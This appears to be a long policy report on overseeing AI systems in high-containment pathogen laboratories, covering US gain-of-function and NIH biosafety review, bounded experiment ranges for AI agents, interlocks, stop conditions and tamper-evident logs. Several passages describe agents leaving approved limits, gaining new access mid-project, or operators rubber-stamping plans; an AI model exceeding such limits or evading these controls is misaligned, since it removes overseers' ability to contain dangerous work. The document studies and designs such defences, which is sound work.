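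The proposal applies only to new data, so it would not restrict viral sequences that are already public. The restricted levels cover only viruses, so data on the anthrax bacterium would fall in BDL-0, the unrestricted level, even though anthrax has been used as a weapon. The proposal also assumes that experimental measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and that the levels would need revision if this became common.

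Restrictions also hinder science. One proposal would lift them for pathogens causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher similarly recommends large new efforts to collect data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the parts most open to misuse.

### By freedom to act

The remaining approach bases oversight on how much an AI system may do before a person checks it. Chan and colleagues rate automated laboratory work as high risk because the possible harm grows with the system's autonomy and the equipment it can access. They call their ratings a guide for governance, not a validated measurement. They recommend requiring human approval before safety-critical actions, limiting the system to the tools it needs, and keeping complete logs.

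It helps to classify AI systems by how much freedom they have. A system may report what it observes, recommend an action, choose actions within limits that people have set, or change those limits itself. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 could choose actions within set limits. A laboratory can usually tell how much freedom a system has from its permissions and connections, without testing the model's knowledge of biology.

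Ranking uses only by how much freedom the AI system has would put an agent that optimises fertiliser microbes above a chatbot that gives bad advice about a lethal virus. The ranking can also mislead if a person approves every suggestion without reading it, because the system then has more freedom in practice than on paper.

### Three uses compared

A hypothetical BSL-3 laboratory studies a virus on the select agent list and has approval for a vaccine project. It uses AI in three ways. One system monitors air pressure and doors and alerts staff to problems. A general-purpose language model helps staff draft procedures for approved experiments. An AI agent picks the next round of experiments in the vaccine project, and robots carry them out. The table shows whether each approach would bring these uses under oversight.

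| Approach | Pressure and door monitor | Drafting assistant | Vaccine agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | No | No, if the experiments stay the same | Depends on which experiments it may choose |
| Capability | No | Probably, because the model knows advanced biology | Probably, especially if it can use design tools |
| Data | No | No, unless staff train it on restricted data | Yes, if it uses or produces restricted data |
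| Freedom to act | No, if it only sends alerts | No, if a person checks each draft | Yes |

The pathogen approach treats all three the same, so it identifies a laboratory that needs care but not the AI system that needs attention.

An AI system can be highly capable and still have little freedom to act. The drafting assistant, for example, may use a language model with extensive virology knowledge, but it only writes text for a qualified person to check. Full review of every draft would achieve little. The main danger is that a draft changes the experiment, perhaps by altering a volume or leaving out a decontamination step, and nobody notices. NIH's draft policy already has a suitable rule, which requires the biosafety committee or its delegate to approve any change that could affect the original safety assessment before anyone carries it out. The rule would also apply to changes that a person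 suggests.

The vaccine agent is hard to assess because its outcome is hard to predict. The project might have passed review because its planned experiments were unlikely to make the virus more dangerous. But vaccine researchers often study how changes in a viral protein affect immunity, and an agent told to find the strongest immune response might test changes that the reviewers never considered. Reviewers need to judge the most dangerous experiment the agent could choose as well as the most likely one. The agent's results might also belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4, which would call for data controls even if every experiment were safe.

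The monitor looks harmless on every measure except the pathogen, but none of the five approaches accounts for what happens if it fails. If staff rely on it and it misses a loss of air pressure, they may keep working in a room from which the virus can escape. An independent alarm would make that failure much less serious. If the monitor could also adjust fans or unlock doors, it would need stricter review.

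### An order of questions

These comparisons suggest asking five questions, starting with facts that the laboratory already knows:

1. **Could the AI system affect work with a dangerous agent, its containment or sensitive data about it?** If not, ordinary rules for software are enough. A novel agent counts as dangerous until someone qualified has classified it.
2. **Could any experiment that the system proposes or chooses lead to one of the seven outcomes?** If so, the project needs the review that the July policy requires, however little freedom the system has.
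3. **What can the system do before a person checks it?** The answer should cover every instrument, account and program it can reach.
4. **If it made a mistake, what would catch the mistake before anyone came to harm?** A separate alarm or a trained reader counts. A second copy of the same model is much weaker protection, because it may make the same error.
5. **Which design tools and restricted data can it use, and what data will it produce?** Laboratories will often need outside help here, such as RAND's index or advice from the developer.

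Questions about outcomes come early because the answers can rule a project out, and there is little point in designing controls for an experiment that the government will not fund. Questions about capability come late because capability is hard for a laboratory to measure and changes whenever a developer updates a model. The laboratory should ask the questions again if it connects the system to new equipment or gives it more freedom.

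The monitor would then need only an entry in a register and a regular test of the independent alarm. The drafting assistant would need a rule that a named, qualified person checks each procedure and sends any significant change to the committee. The vaccine agent would need a full review of the limits on its choices, the tools it can use and the data it will produce.

### The burden on reviewers

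A scheme this broad could overwhelm the people who run it, because AI is becoming part of ordinary software and biosafety committees already have other work. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. Overloaded reviewers may also give less attention to the few projects that could do serious harm.

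The usual approach is to match the level of review to the risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes risk levels and tiered access for biological AI tools. NIH's draft policy applies the same idea to experiments. Some higher-risk work needs approval from both NIH and the local committee, while most other work needs only the committee's approval. For lower-risk projects, one committee member or a small group may give approval.

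Tiered review can save a lot of time. Suppose an institution has 200 uses of AI to consider each year, and a full review takes ten hours. Reviewing them all in full would take 2,000 hours. If 160 need only a ten-minute registration, 30 need an hour with a biosafety officer and ten need full review, the total is about 157 hours. The ten full reviews take 100 of those hours, so the saving depends on keeping that group small.

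Tiers work only if someone sorts the cases correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules because earlier dual-use policies required scientists to judge whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague. But their own data levels use the same phrase, and they acknowledge that much work remains to make the definitions precise. Clear rules are faster and more consistent than expert judgement, but they leave gaps that a careful expert would notice. A sensible compromise is to use clear rules for the first sorting, let any reviewer move a case to a higher tier, and check a random sample of cases in the lowest tier, since researchers who want to avoid delay have a reason to describe an AI agent as a drafting assistant.

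## Reviewing a project before it begins

In the United States, a project with a dangerous pathogen can face two reviews before it starts. One, under the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, determines whether the government may fund it. In the other, the institution's biosafety committee decides whether the laboratory can do the work safely. Both rely on a description of the planned experiments. If an AI agent will choose the experiments during the project, nobody can fully describe them in advance, so reviewers have to approve limits on the agent's choices instead.

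### The federal review chain

Under the US Government policy, the lead scientist must attest in writing, before applying for federal money, whether her project falls into the banned category (dangerous gain-of-function research) or the one that needs further review (potential dangerous gain-of-function research). This first step is already difficult for the vaccine project described in the previous section, because her attestation has to cover experiments that the AI agent has not yet chosen.

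If a scientist flags her project as potentially dangerous, she and her institution's review entity analyse its risks and benefits before she applies for funding. The review entity is a panel of at least five people who know enough about the life sciences to judge such work and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. If a funding agency is considering the project, the scientist and the panel write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and adding precautions to such research is not enough.

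A designated official at the institution certifies that each application for federal funding is accurate and truthful, including those for projects nobody has flagged. The funding agency then checks the scientists' attestations, looks for projects they should have flagged, and sends any potentially dangerous projects to the independent review body.

This body is a single panel of officials and experts serving the whole government. It should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, where practicable. An expedited review takes at most 30 days, but is available only if the likely benefits exceed the risks and the research is either needed for a declared emergency or critical to national security. The agency considers the recommendation and makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the scientist and her institution must accept the agency's conditions, and the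 institution's panel must check at least once a year that she is following the plan.

Most projects will never reach the independent review body, because the scientist will attest that they are not potentially dangerous. The body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, chosen at random. Even at the maximum rate, a single false attestation has a three-in-four chance of escaping audit. If an institution files ten false attestations, the body has about a 94% chance of auditing at least one at that rate. The audits are therefore much better at exposing an institution that is regularly careless than at catching one bad project.

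A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue under the same law and keep a share of the proceeds, so a colleague who knows an attestation is false has a financial reason to sue.

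Scientists can also lose funding for an honest mistake. If a result suggests that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify her institution and the funder within 24 hours. She may face penalties if she fails to recognise such a result, a particular problem when an AI agent can produce results faster than she can read them. Cautious scientists may respond by flagging almost everything, leaving the review body less time for the projects that need review.

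### The biosafety committee

NIH's draft policy sets out the second review. Its biosafety committee may share members with the review entity in the July policy, but the two do different jobs.

| | Institutional review entity (July policy) | Biosafety committee (draft NIH policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could this be dangerous gain-of-function research, and how do its benefits compare with its risks? | What containment, training and precautions does the work need? |
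| Members | At least five people with life-science expertise | At least five people, including two from outside the institution and, for BSL-3 or BSL-4 work, a biological safety officer |
| Projects covered | Federally funded projects that may be potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money |
| Length of approval | Check at least once a year | Up to three years, then a completely new review |
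| Changes to the project | The scientist halts work and reports any change that increases the potential danger | The committee or its delegate approves any change that could affect safety before the work is done |

The draft would bring more research before these committees. The current rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft also covers unmodified agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). An institution could not begin any research under the policy until NIH had approved its written assurance that it will comply.

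The draft also lets one committee member or a small group approve minor amendments to a project. This could help when an AI agent makes frequent small changes, since the full committee would not need to meet each time. But a delegate who receives a new request every few days may start approving them with little thought, and a series of minor changes can add up to a major one. Delegates must report each approval to the full committee, which gives it a chance to notice when the changes are adding up.

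### What has been set up so far

Much of this system did not yet exist when the government announced it. NIH's 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept projects already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until agencies issued guidance and set up the review body. The pause began in June 2025, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

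The policy is dated 20 July, which gave the government until 18 October to set up the independent review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their review entities. The November date assumes a 120-day deadline for the guidance, but the policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days.

Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, contains no NIH guidance on the July policy and no information on whether the review body exists. The draft biosafety policy is listed as still under consideration after comments closed on 19 October. On this evidence, some scientists have waited about 17 months for a review that may not have begun, and a vaccine project like the one above would also have to wait if its lead scientist flagged it.

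### Reviewers who understand AI

Neither the July policy nor the draft NIH policy requires a reviewer who understands AI. The US Government lists 13 areas of expertise for the independent review body, including cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. AI is not one of them, though the body may add others. The NIH draft lets biosafety committees consult outside experts, but it mentions AI only in its definition of a novel agent.

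The gap is not limited to the United States. In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026) examined biosafety bodies across Africa and found that they had little AI expertise. The certification programmes of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention cover physical containment and laboratory safety, but have no training tier for auditing AI-assisted biological design. The researchers recommend adding questions about AI to existing reviews, which is more realistic than creating a separate system where trained inspectors are already scarce. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, who work on viruses, offer some support for this. They want policies on dual-use research to reflect the risks from AI, according to a summary of their *Nature* article in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

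Without this expertise, reviewers can miss important changes. The July policy requires scientists to tell their funders when key personnel change, but it has no similar rule for replacing the AI model that chooses the experiments. The draft NIH policy would require approval if the new model could affect safety, but someone would first have to recognise that it could.

AI-designed organisms also complicate the draft's risk assessment. For an organism that combines genetic sequences from several sources, reviewers first consider the risk group of each source, then what the sequences do, and finally how they might act together. An AI-designed sequence may have no close natural source. Reviewers would then have to rely on predictions of what it does, perhaps from the same kind of tool that designed it.

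A reviewer with experience of AI systems should ask at least five questions:

1. What is the AI system for, and would a simpler tool do? A program that picks from a short, fixed menu is much easier to review than a general-purpose agent.
2. Which version will the laboratory use, and who can change it? If the developer can update the model remotely, tests of the old version may no longer apply.
3. What can the system reach, and could that change during the project? At Ginkgo, GPT-5 gained internet access partway through, a change that a committee would want to approve first.
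4. How has it failed in tests? Reviewers need to see the failures as well as the average score, preferably from a trial with harmless material on the same equipment. A developer that reports no failures has probably not tested the system hard enough.
5. Who can stop it, and what happens when they do? The person needs the authority to interrupt an expensive experiment, and the robots must be able to halt without leaving dangerous material exposed.

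A biologist could ask these questions but might struggle to judge the answers. Few institutions will have a suitable expert on staff, and the supplier of the AI system has a conflict of interest. Several institutions could share an independent consultant, which the draft NIH policy would allow.

### Approving a range of experiments

The vaccine agent creates a more basic problem than a shortage of expertise. A biosafety committee can approve a plan for up to three years, but the agent changes the plan after every round. The committee might be able to approve each round if rounds were infrequent, as in the Ginkgo project, which had six in six months. But no committee could examine each experiment, because those rounds tested about 4,900 mixtures each on average.

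The committee could instead approve a range of experiments by specifying which materials the agent may use, which modifications it may make and how many rounds it may run. The agent could choose any experiment within those limits but would need the committee's approval to go outside them. In the vaccine project, the committee might allow three rounds in which the agent can vary the vaccine but cannot alter the virus.

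Listing what the agent may change, and keeping everything else fixed, is safer than listing what it must not do. At Ginkgo, a list of permitted changes would have let the checking program reject GPT-5's altered buffer volume even if nobody had foreseen that error. The program that enforces the limits should also be separate from the agent, and the agent should be unable to edit it.

Even a short list can allow a huge number of experiments. Suppose the agent can vary ten features of a vaccine and has four options for each, including the original. That gives 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, designs. If each design may change no more than two features, there are only 436: the original, 30 designs with one change and 405 with two. This limit makes the range far easier to assess. It also makes the agent less useful, because the best vaccine may need three changes, but the committee can widen the range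 after seeing the first results.

Even a smaller range of permitted changes may be unsafe, because two changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. If the experts are not confident that every permitted combination is acceptable, the committee should narrow the range or require a person to approve each experiment.

It is unclear whether US rules would permit this kind of approval. The NIH draft requires investigators and committees to assess the risk of "each specific experiment". If that means every combination the agent tests, a bounded range would not be enough. If it means each type of experiment, the committee could assess the whole range at the start, and a choice within it would not count as a change to the project. NIH could clarify this in the final policy. Under the July policy, a bounded range could be part of the risk mitigation plan if it excluded all dangerous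 gain-of-function research.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to AI medical devices in advance. A company whose software detects tumours in scans, for example, would normally need new authorisation for a significant change. A law passed in December 2022 lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA published detailed guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

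The comparison works best for updates to the AI model. A biosafety committee could agree in advance to let the laboratory install any new version that passes a fixed set of tests, and require review of any that fails. The comparison is weaker for experiments. A device company can test new software on stored scans before using it on patients, but a laboratory often cannot learn what a modified pathogen will do without making it. Trials with harmless substitutes can show whether the agent stays within its limits, but not whether the committee set the right limits.

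### The dispute over the July policy

Many infectious-disease specialists think the policy's terms are too vague. ASM (2026), a professional society for microbiologists, calls the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but allows review of research that "could potentially result in" one. It requires a potential outcome to have a non-trivial likelihood, but doesn't define a substantial risk. Two competent panels could therefore agree about the science but disagree about whether the government may fund the research. The problem is worse with an AI agent, because the panels would also have to estimate which experiments it will choose.

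Even some people who favour stricter rules share this concern. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how the government applies it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

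Critics also fear that the country will be less prepared for outbreaks. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) that ending all funding for gain-of-function studies would undermine "our primary defense". This overstates the ban, which covers only dangerous gain-of-function studies and allows work on vaccines and treatments. But scientists facing a five-year loss of funding may also abandon work that the policy permits. It is too early to measure how many will.

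Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would do little to prevent someone from misusing published results.

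The third complaint is about the burden on institutions. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, told Infection Control Today that the government should identify the gap in existing safeguards before it creates another committee. COGR, an association of US research institutions, raised a similar concern about the 2024 policy, warning that it placed "substantial new burdens" on researchers, review panels and administrators. The July policy adds annual training, certification of applications and reports on privately funded work. Institutions must pay for these even if they have no potentially dangerous projects.

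The government mainly argues that some experiments could cause so much harm that no likely benefit would justify them. Nextgov reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gives three principles for the policy: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, the whole research system must assess and monitor risk, and everyone involved must be accountable for doing so. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) similarly describes evaluating each experiment as a responsibility all scientists share.

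In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson argues that critics confuse two kinds of research. He supports work on dangerous natural viruses, which already threaten people. For example, scientists could reassure the public about an outbreak on a cruise ship because they had studied the hantavirus responsible and knew that it did not spread easily between people. He objects to making viruses more dangerous than they are in nature, and challenges critics to name one case in which this helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

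That challenge is reasonable, since those who want to run the greatest risks should be able to show some benefit. But his distinction does not settle where the policy's boundary lies, because researchers can change a virus without knowing beforehand whether it will become more dangerous. The US Government also acknowledges that some research of this kind will contribute to medical products. The case for refusing to fund the most dangerous experiments is strong, but the critics are right that scientists cannot comply with the policy if they cannot tell which experiments it covers. Agency guidance with worked examples would help, particularly if some involved AI agents.

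### Signs of a weak review

A dispute at Boston University in 2022 exposed a gap in review. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), the university said its safety committee and the city's public health commission had approved experiments with the virus that causes COVID-19. But its scientists had not notified NIH. The university argued they did not have to, because it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH had funded related research. NIH began to examine the matter only after the work was done. A biosecurity adviser to the government called it "an epic communication failure".

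This case partly answers Doran's question about what gap the new rules fill. Under the July policy, an institution with federal life-sciences funding must tell its main funder each year about potentially dangerous projects that others pay for. The funder might not learn about an experiment until after it had ended, since the policy only encourages institutions to give privately funded work an equivalent review.

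A committee's records may show other weaknesses. The draft NIH policy would require committees to publish their minutes, so outsiders could see whether members asked about an AI system or only recorded its name. A committee that approves every project without conditions may have excellent applicants, or it may be failing to look for problems. If an AI agent runs for a year without any request going back to the committee, someone should check whether the permitted range was too wide or the laboratory ignored it. If later audits often contradicted scientists' attestations, that would be clearer evidence of failure.

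Serious accidents are too rare to show whether reviews work, so an institution can learn more by testing its reviewers directly. It could give two panels the same proposal and compare their decisions, or submit a fictional project with a deliberate flaw, such as an AI agent with access to an instrument it does not need. If the panel approves the fictional project, the institution can correct the review process before a similar flaw gets through in a real one.

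## Limits, records and incident reports while the work runs

After a committee approves a range of experiments, the laboratory still has to keep the AI agent within that range once the robots start. Five controls can help: restricted access to the AI, limits on what it may order or start, physical interlocks, stop conditions, and records that nobody can alter unnoticed. All five can fail, some without any visible sign, so the laboratory also needs a way to detect failures. When a control does fail, an incident report can warn other laboratories.

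GovAI has proposed four first steps. Two are controls of this kind: biosafety credentials for people who use high-risk AI models, and stop conditions for self-driving laboratories. The others are a registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, and biosafety checks by insurers, grant-makers and investors.

### Access for verified users

The first control limits AI systems that could help with dangerous biology to people with a good reason to use them and the training to use them safely. GovAI would require a biosafety certificate or assurance before anyone could use an AI model with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. The AI company would run the check but rely on institutions to confirm who is trained and to report when someone leaves.

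The US already runs a similar check on people who want access to select agents. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars the person, and approval lasts three years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 8,902 people held approval at the end of 2024, and the programme barred 18 people that year. So few refusals could mean that unsuitable people rarely apply, or that the search rarely identifies them. The search does not test laboratory skills, which a biosafety certificate would cover.

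Access controls fail when colleagues share an account, when an approved insider abuses her access, or when someone switches to an unrestricted tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to imitate restricted tools using published papers and open-source software, or find other tools that bypass the safeguards. An institution can spot some failures in its login records, such as an account that is active while its owner is on leave, but it will rarely notice a scientist who has moved to another tool.

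In the vaccine project, only named staff should be able to instruct the agent. The agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than theirs, and it should expire when the committee's approval does. If the agent worked through a scientist's account, nobody could later tell which of them had started a particular step.

### Limits on what the AI may order or start

The second control is a checking program like Ginkgo's, which refuses any command outside the approved range. The biosafety officer should set the list of permitted actions, and software staff outside the project should maintain the program. Purchases need a limit too, because an agent that can buy materials could bring in something the reviewers never considered. A person should place every order, even though some DNA suppliers screen what they sell.

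*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, explains why the agent's own judgement is not enough. A language model can write a command that is correctly formed but dangerous to carry out, which the paper calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Its remedy is to take every action through six steps:

1. The agent submits a request, and the system logs it with the agent's reasoning.
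2. The system reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. It simulates the action in a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory.
4. It checks the whole simulated sequence against the limits, since an action can end safely after passing through an unsafe state.
5. The robot carries out the action while sensors track it, and the system aborts if the readings stray too far from the prediction.
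6. The system confirms that the result matches the request and releases the equipment.

This should work well for collisions and overheating, which engineers can simulate. It is much less useful for predicting what a modified virus will do. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that mathematical limits on equipment cannot cover hazards missing from the model or replace checks for contamination.

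When the program lacks a rule it needs, as at Ginkgo, the first sign may be a physical discrepancy, such as a well with too much liquid. A sudden rise in refused commands is also a warning and may mean that an update has changed the agent's behaviour. A long period with no refusals could mean that the program has stopped working, which staff can check by occasionally submitting a forbidden command with only harmless material loaded.

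The laboratory could also require a person to approve each plan. Osprey, a control system that *Safe-SDL* describes, requires this approval before any equipment moves, and shows the approver the steps, the resources needed and a safety assessment. The usual objection is that people start approving plans without reading them. *Safe-SDL* accepts that too much information wears down an operator's attention, and recommends highlighting anomalies and hiding routine updates, which helps only if the software can recognise an anomaly.

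How well sign-off works depends heavily on how many plans a reviewer has to read. Ginkgo ran 480 plates in six months, or about four each working day, few enough for one person to read each plan carefully. If the agent worked ten times as fast, the reviewer would have to read 37 plans a day. The laboratory can test her attention by occasionally inserting a flawed plan that the robots are blocked from running. If she approves it, the laboratory should send her fewer plans or narrow the agent's range.

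*Safe-SDL* would give an AI system more freedom only after a run of operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and would automatically withdraw that freedom after an incident. Automatic withdrawal is sensible, but hundreds of operations without an incident are weak evidence that a system is safe enough for a high-containment laboratory. After 300 such operations, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, a laboratory would have about 50 incidents in its next 5,000 operations.

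### Interlocks outside the AI's reach

An interlock is a device that physically prevents an unsafe action, like the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. In a high-containment laboratory, an interlock can stop both doors of an airlock from opening at once, or cut a robot's power when someone opens its enclosure. It should still work if the agent, the checking program and the network all fail. Facility engineers install and test interlocks, and neither the agent nor the scientists who direct it should be able to change the settings.

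*Safe-SDL* also describes a more flexible safeguard, called a control barrier function, that corrects a command instead of blocking it. Let *h* be the safety margin, the distance between the current state and the limit. The controller lets *h* shrink no faster than *γh*, where *γ* is a constant the engineers choose. If the agent's command obeys this rule, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the controller replaces it with the closest command that does.

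Suppose, using invented numbers, that the air in a robot's enclosure must stay at least 20 pascals below the pressure of the room, and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. When the enclosure is 50 pascals below, the margin is 30, so the agent may let the pressure rise by up to 3 pascals a minute. At 25 pascals below, the margin is 5 and the maximum is 0.5 pascals a minute. The maximum falls gradually as the margin shrinks, and reaches zero at 20 pascals below.

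In the *Safe-SDL* design, this controller runs on its own hardware, below the program that checks plans. *Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting through several independent layers. That is true only if the layers are independent. If they all rely on one pressure sensor and it sticks at a safe reading, they will all fail together, so the interlock should have its own sensor.

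Interlocks also fail when parts wear out or when staff tape down a switch to save time. The failure may not show until someone needs the interlock, so engineers have to test it. A fault that can arise at any time will go unnoticed for an average of six months if they test once a year, and about two weeks if they test monthly.

Connecting equipment to a network exposes it to AI-aided intrusions like those that Anthropic reported in 2026, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that networks of automated laboratories increase the reach and speed of failures and misuse. Interlocks should therefore stay off the network, while monitoring data can leave through a link that cannot carry commands back in. Suppliers then cannot repair the equipment remotely, so an engineer may have to enter the containment area. In the vaccine project, the added protection justifies this drawback for airflow, doors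 and waste decontamination.

Interlocks can't stop harmful information from leaving the building. A protocol can do damage even if no robot carries it out, so *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* calls for separate controls for equipment safety and biosecurity. It recommends that laboratories write down which requests are in scope, which models and databases the AI can reach, when a person must review a request, and who decides what to release. The vaccine agent would need such rules for its results no matter how good the interlocks were.

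### Stop conditions

A stop condition is a result or event, fixed in advance, at which an experiment must halt until people have reviewed it. GovAI wants new physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories to include stop conditions. The July policy already has one, since it requires work to halt after a worrying result, but it relies on the scientist noticing that result, whereas software can check every result as it arrives.

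The vaccine project might have these three:

| Stop condition | Immediate response | Who must agree to a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Virus in a test sample behaves differently from virus in the comparison samples, by more than a limit set before the project began | Robots close and store the samples, and the agent can plan no further experiments | The biosafety officer and a virologist from outside the project, after any review that the July policy requires |
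| Air pressure leaves its permitted range, or the monitor stops sending readings | Robots secure open samples and halt, and staff follow the emergency plan | The biosafety officer and a facility engineer |
| The agent makes three requests in one round that fall outside its approved range | The agent loses access to the robots, and staff preserve its log | The biosafety officer and someone with AI expertise |

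The lead scientist cannot approve a restart, because she has the most to lose from a delay. Any worker should be able to stop the work manually without showing that one of the stop conditions has occurred.

The first condition can stop the work only after the unusual virus exists. If the robots prepare 400 samples at once and read the results afterwards, the stop protects only later rounds. If they worked in batches of 40, a warning from one batch could stop the next one from being made. The committee's limits on what the agent may change still matter more, because they can prevent even the first dangerous sample.

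The limit is also hard to choose. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve and the limit is two standard deviations from the average, about 18 of every 400 harmless samples will cross it. At three standard deviations, about one will. The looser limit spares staff many false alarms, but it is more likely to miss a real change. If staff restart work within minutes of most stops, the limit is probably too tight or they have stopped taking it seriously. If a year passes with no stops, someone should check that the software can still trigger one.

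### AI monitoring in a Taiwanese laboratory

Automatic stops depend on accurate detection. In *Enhancing safety with an AI-empowered assessment and monitoring system for BSL-3 facilities*, Fan, Hsu and colleagues (2024) describe a camera system for a BSL-3 laboratory in Taiwan. They knew of no earlier study of AI for this purpose. The system monitors people, not air pressure or filters. Workers there normally check each other's protective clothing in pairs before going in, but the researchers say this routine can become "purely procedural".

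With the new system, each person stands in front of a camera at the entrance while an image-recognition model checks whether gloves, hood, respirator, shoe covers and other items are present and worn correctly. If it finds a problem, the person must pass a second photograph before entering. Inside the laboratory, another model checks each image for someone in a marked alert zone who is opening the refrigerator that holds pathogens or pressing the button on a centrifuge. If it finds someone doing so, the system sends the image to a designated group of staff and stores a copy.

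The researchers trained the entrance model on 4,112 images and the indoor model on 3,347. The entrance model reached 97.52% accuracy and 97.03% recall, meaning it found 97.03% of what it should have found. The indoor model reached 90% accuracy and 85% recall, so it missed about 15 of every 100 things it should have found.

These are good results for image recognition, at least at the entrance. But Fan and colleagues conclude that the system "significantly reduces the risk of exposure to pathogens", and accuracy on images cannot show that. They would have needed to compare exposures, or at least dressing errors, with and without the system. They also describe the AI check both as an additional layer of protection and as a replacement for the manual check. If the manual check stays, a colleague may still notice a fault the camera missed, but if the AI replaces it, the worker enters the laboratory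 with that fault.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than one would expect from the accuracy figures. If one worker in 100 were wrongly dressed and the system flagged 2.5% of the others by mistake, 1,000 entries would produce about ten correct alarms and 25 false ones. Staff who learned that most alarms were false might start to ignore them.

The study also covered only one site, where staff wore one model of respirator and one type of suit, so the system might perform worse in a laboratory with different equipment or lighting. Before relying on such a system, a laboratory should photograph its own staff, some with deliberate faults in their protective clothing, and count how many faults the model misses.

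### Records that reveal tampering

Good records let investigators work out what happened and make it harder for an insider to hide a theft. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AI systems that run experiments need complete provenance, a full account of where each result came from. For the vaccine agent, the log should include the model's version, its instructions and data, every request it made (including refused ones), who approved each plan, and what the robots did.

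SIPRI reports that there is no global standard for keeping or checking digital records in high-containment laboratories, and that outsiders can rarely review those records. It suggests using distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains. Each entry in the ledger carries a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. Several computers hold copies of the ledger, so if someone rewrote all of it on one computer, that copy would differ from the others.

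SIPRI would use the same method to track pathogen samples. Each sample would have a digital identifier, the ledger would record its storage, transfers and destruction, and AI would check those records against the inventory. The evidence so far comes from easier settings. For example, a 2023 proof of concept used IBM's blockchain for stored biological samples, and an airline association's trial tracked shipments of medicines. SIPRI notes that existing tools mostly serve single facilities and produce data that are hard to compare.

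A ledger protects an entry only after someone has made it. If a worker records the wrong vial or leaves out an experiment, the ledger will preserve the false account. The institution's records staff can run the ledger, but someone else has to count the samples periodically, because a mismatch between the freezer and the ledger may be the only sign of a false entry.

Detailed records can also expose sensitive work. SIPRI calls balancing traceability and commercial confidentiality a key challenge. A thief might also want a complete log of the vaccine agent's experiments. Logs can leak by accident too. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention cases in which people's use of self-driving laboratories and their chat interfaces exposed personal information.

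The laboratory can avoid much of this problem by keeping the full log on its own premises and sending only the latest code to an outside body each day. The code reveals nothing useful about the experiments, but an inspector who visits later can use it to confirm that nobody has changed the log since. This gives much of the protection of a distributed ledger and is far simpler to run. But the outside body could not spot problems between visits, so the laboratory would still need one of its own staff to read the log.

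### What US laboratories must report

Under the select agent rules, a laboratory must report a theft, loss or release as soon as it discovers one. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins* counts any exposure of a worker as a release, as well as any escape of an agent beyond the primary barriers. For a theft or loss, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require the laboratory to give the name of the agent, the quantity, the time, the room and the police or other agencies it has notified. The laboratory must also submit a completed form within seven days.

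Laboratories reported 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts in 2024. None of the releases made anyone ill. One laboratory recovered the material it had lost, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors. The programme had referred all nine losses to the FBI, so better inventories would have saved both investigators and laboratories some work.

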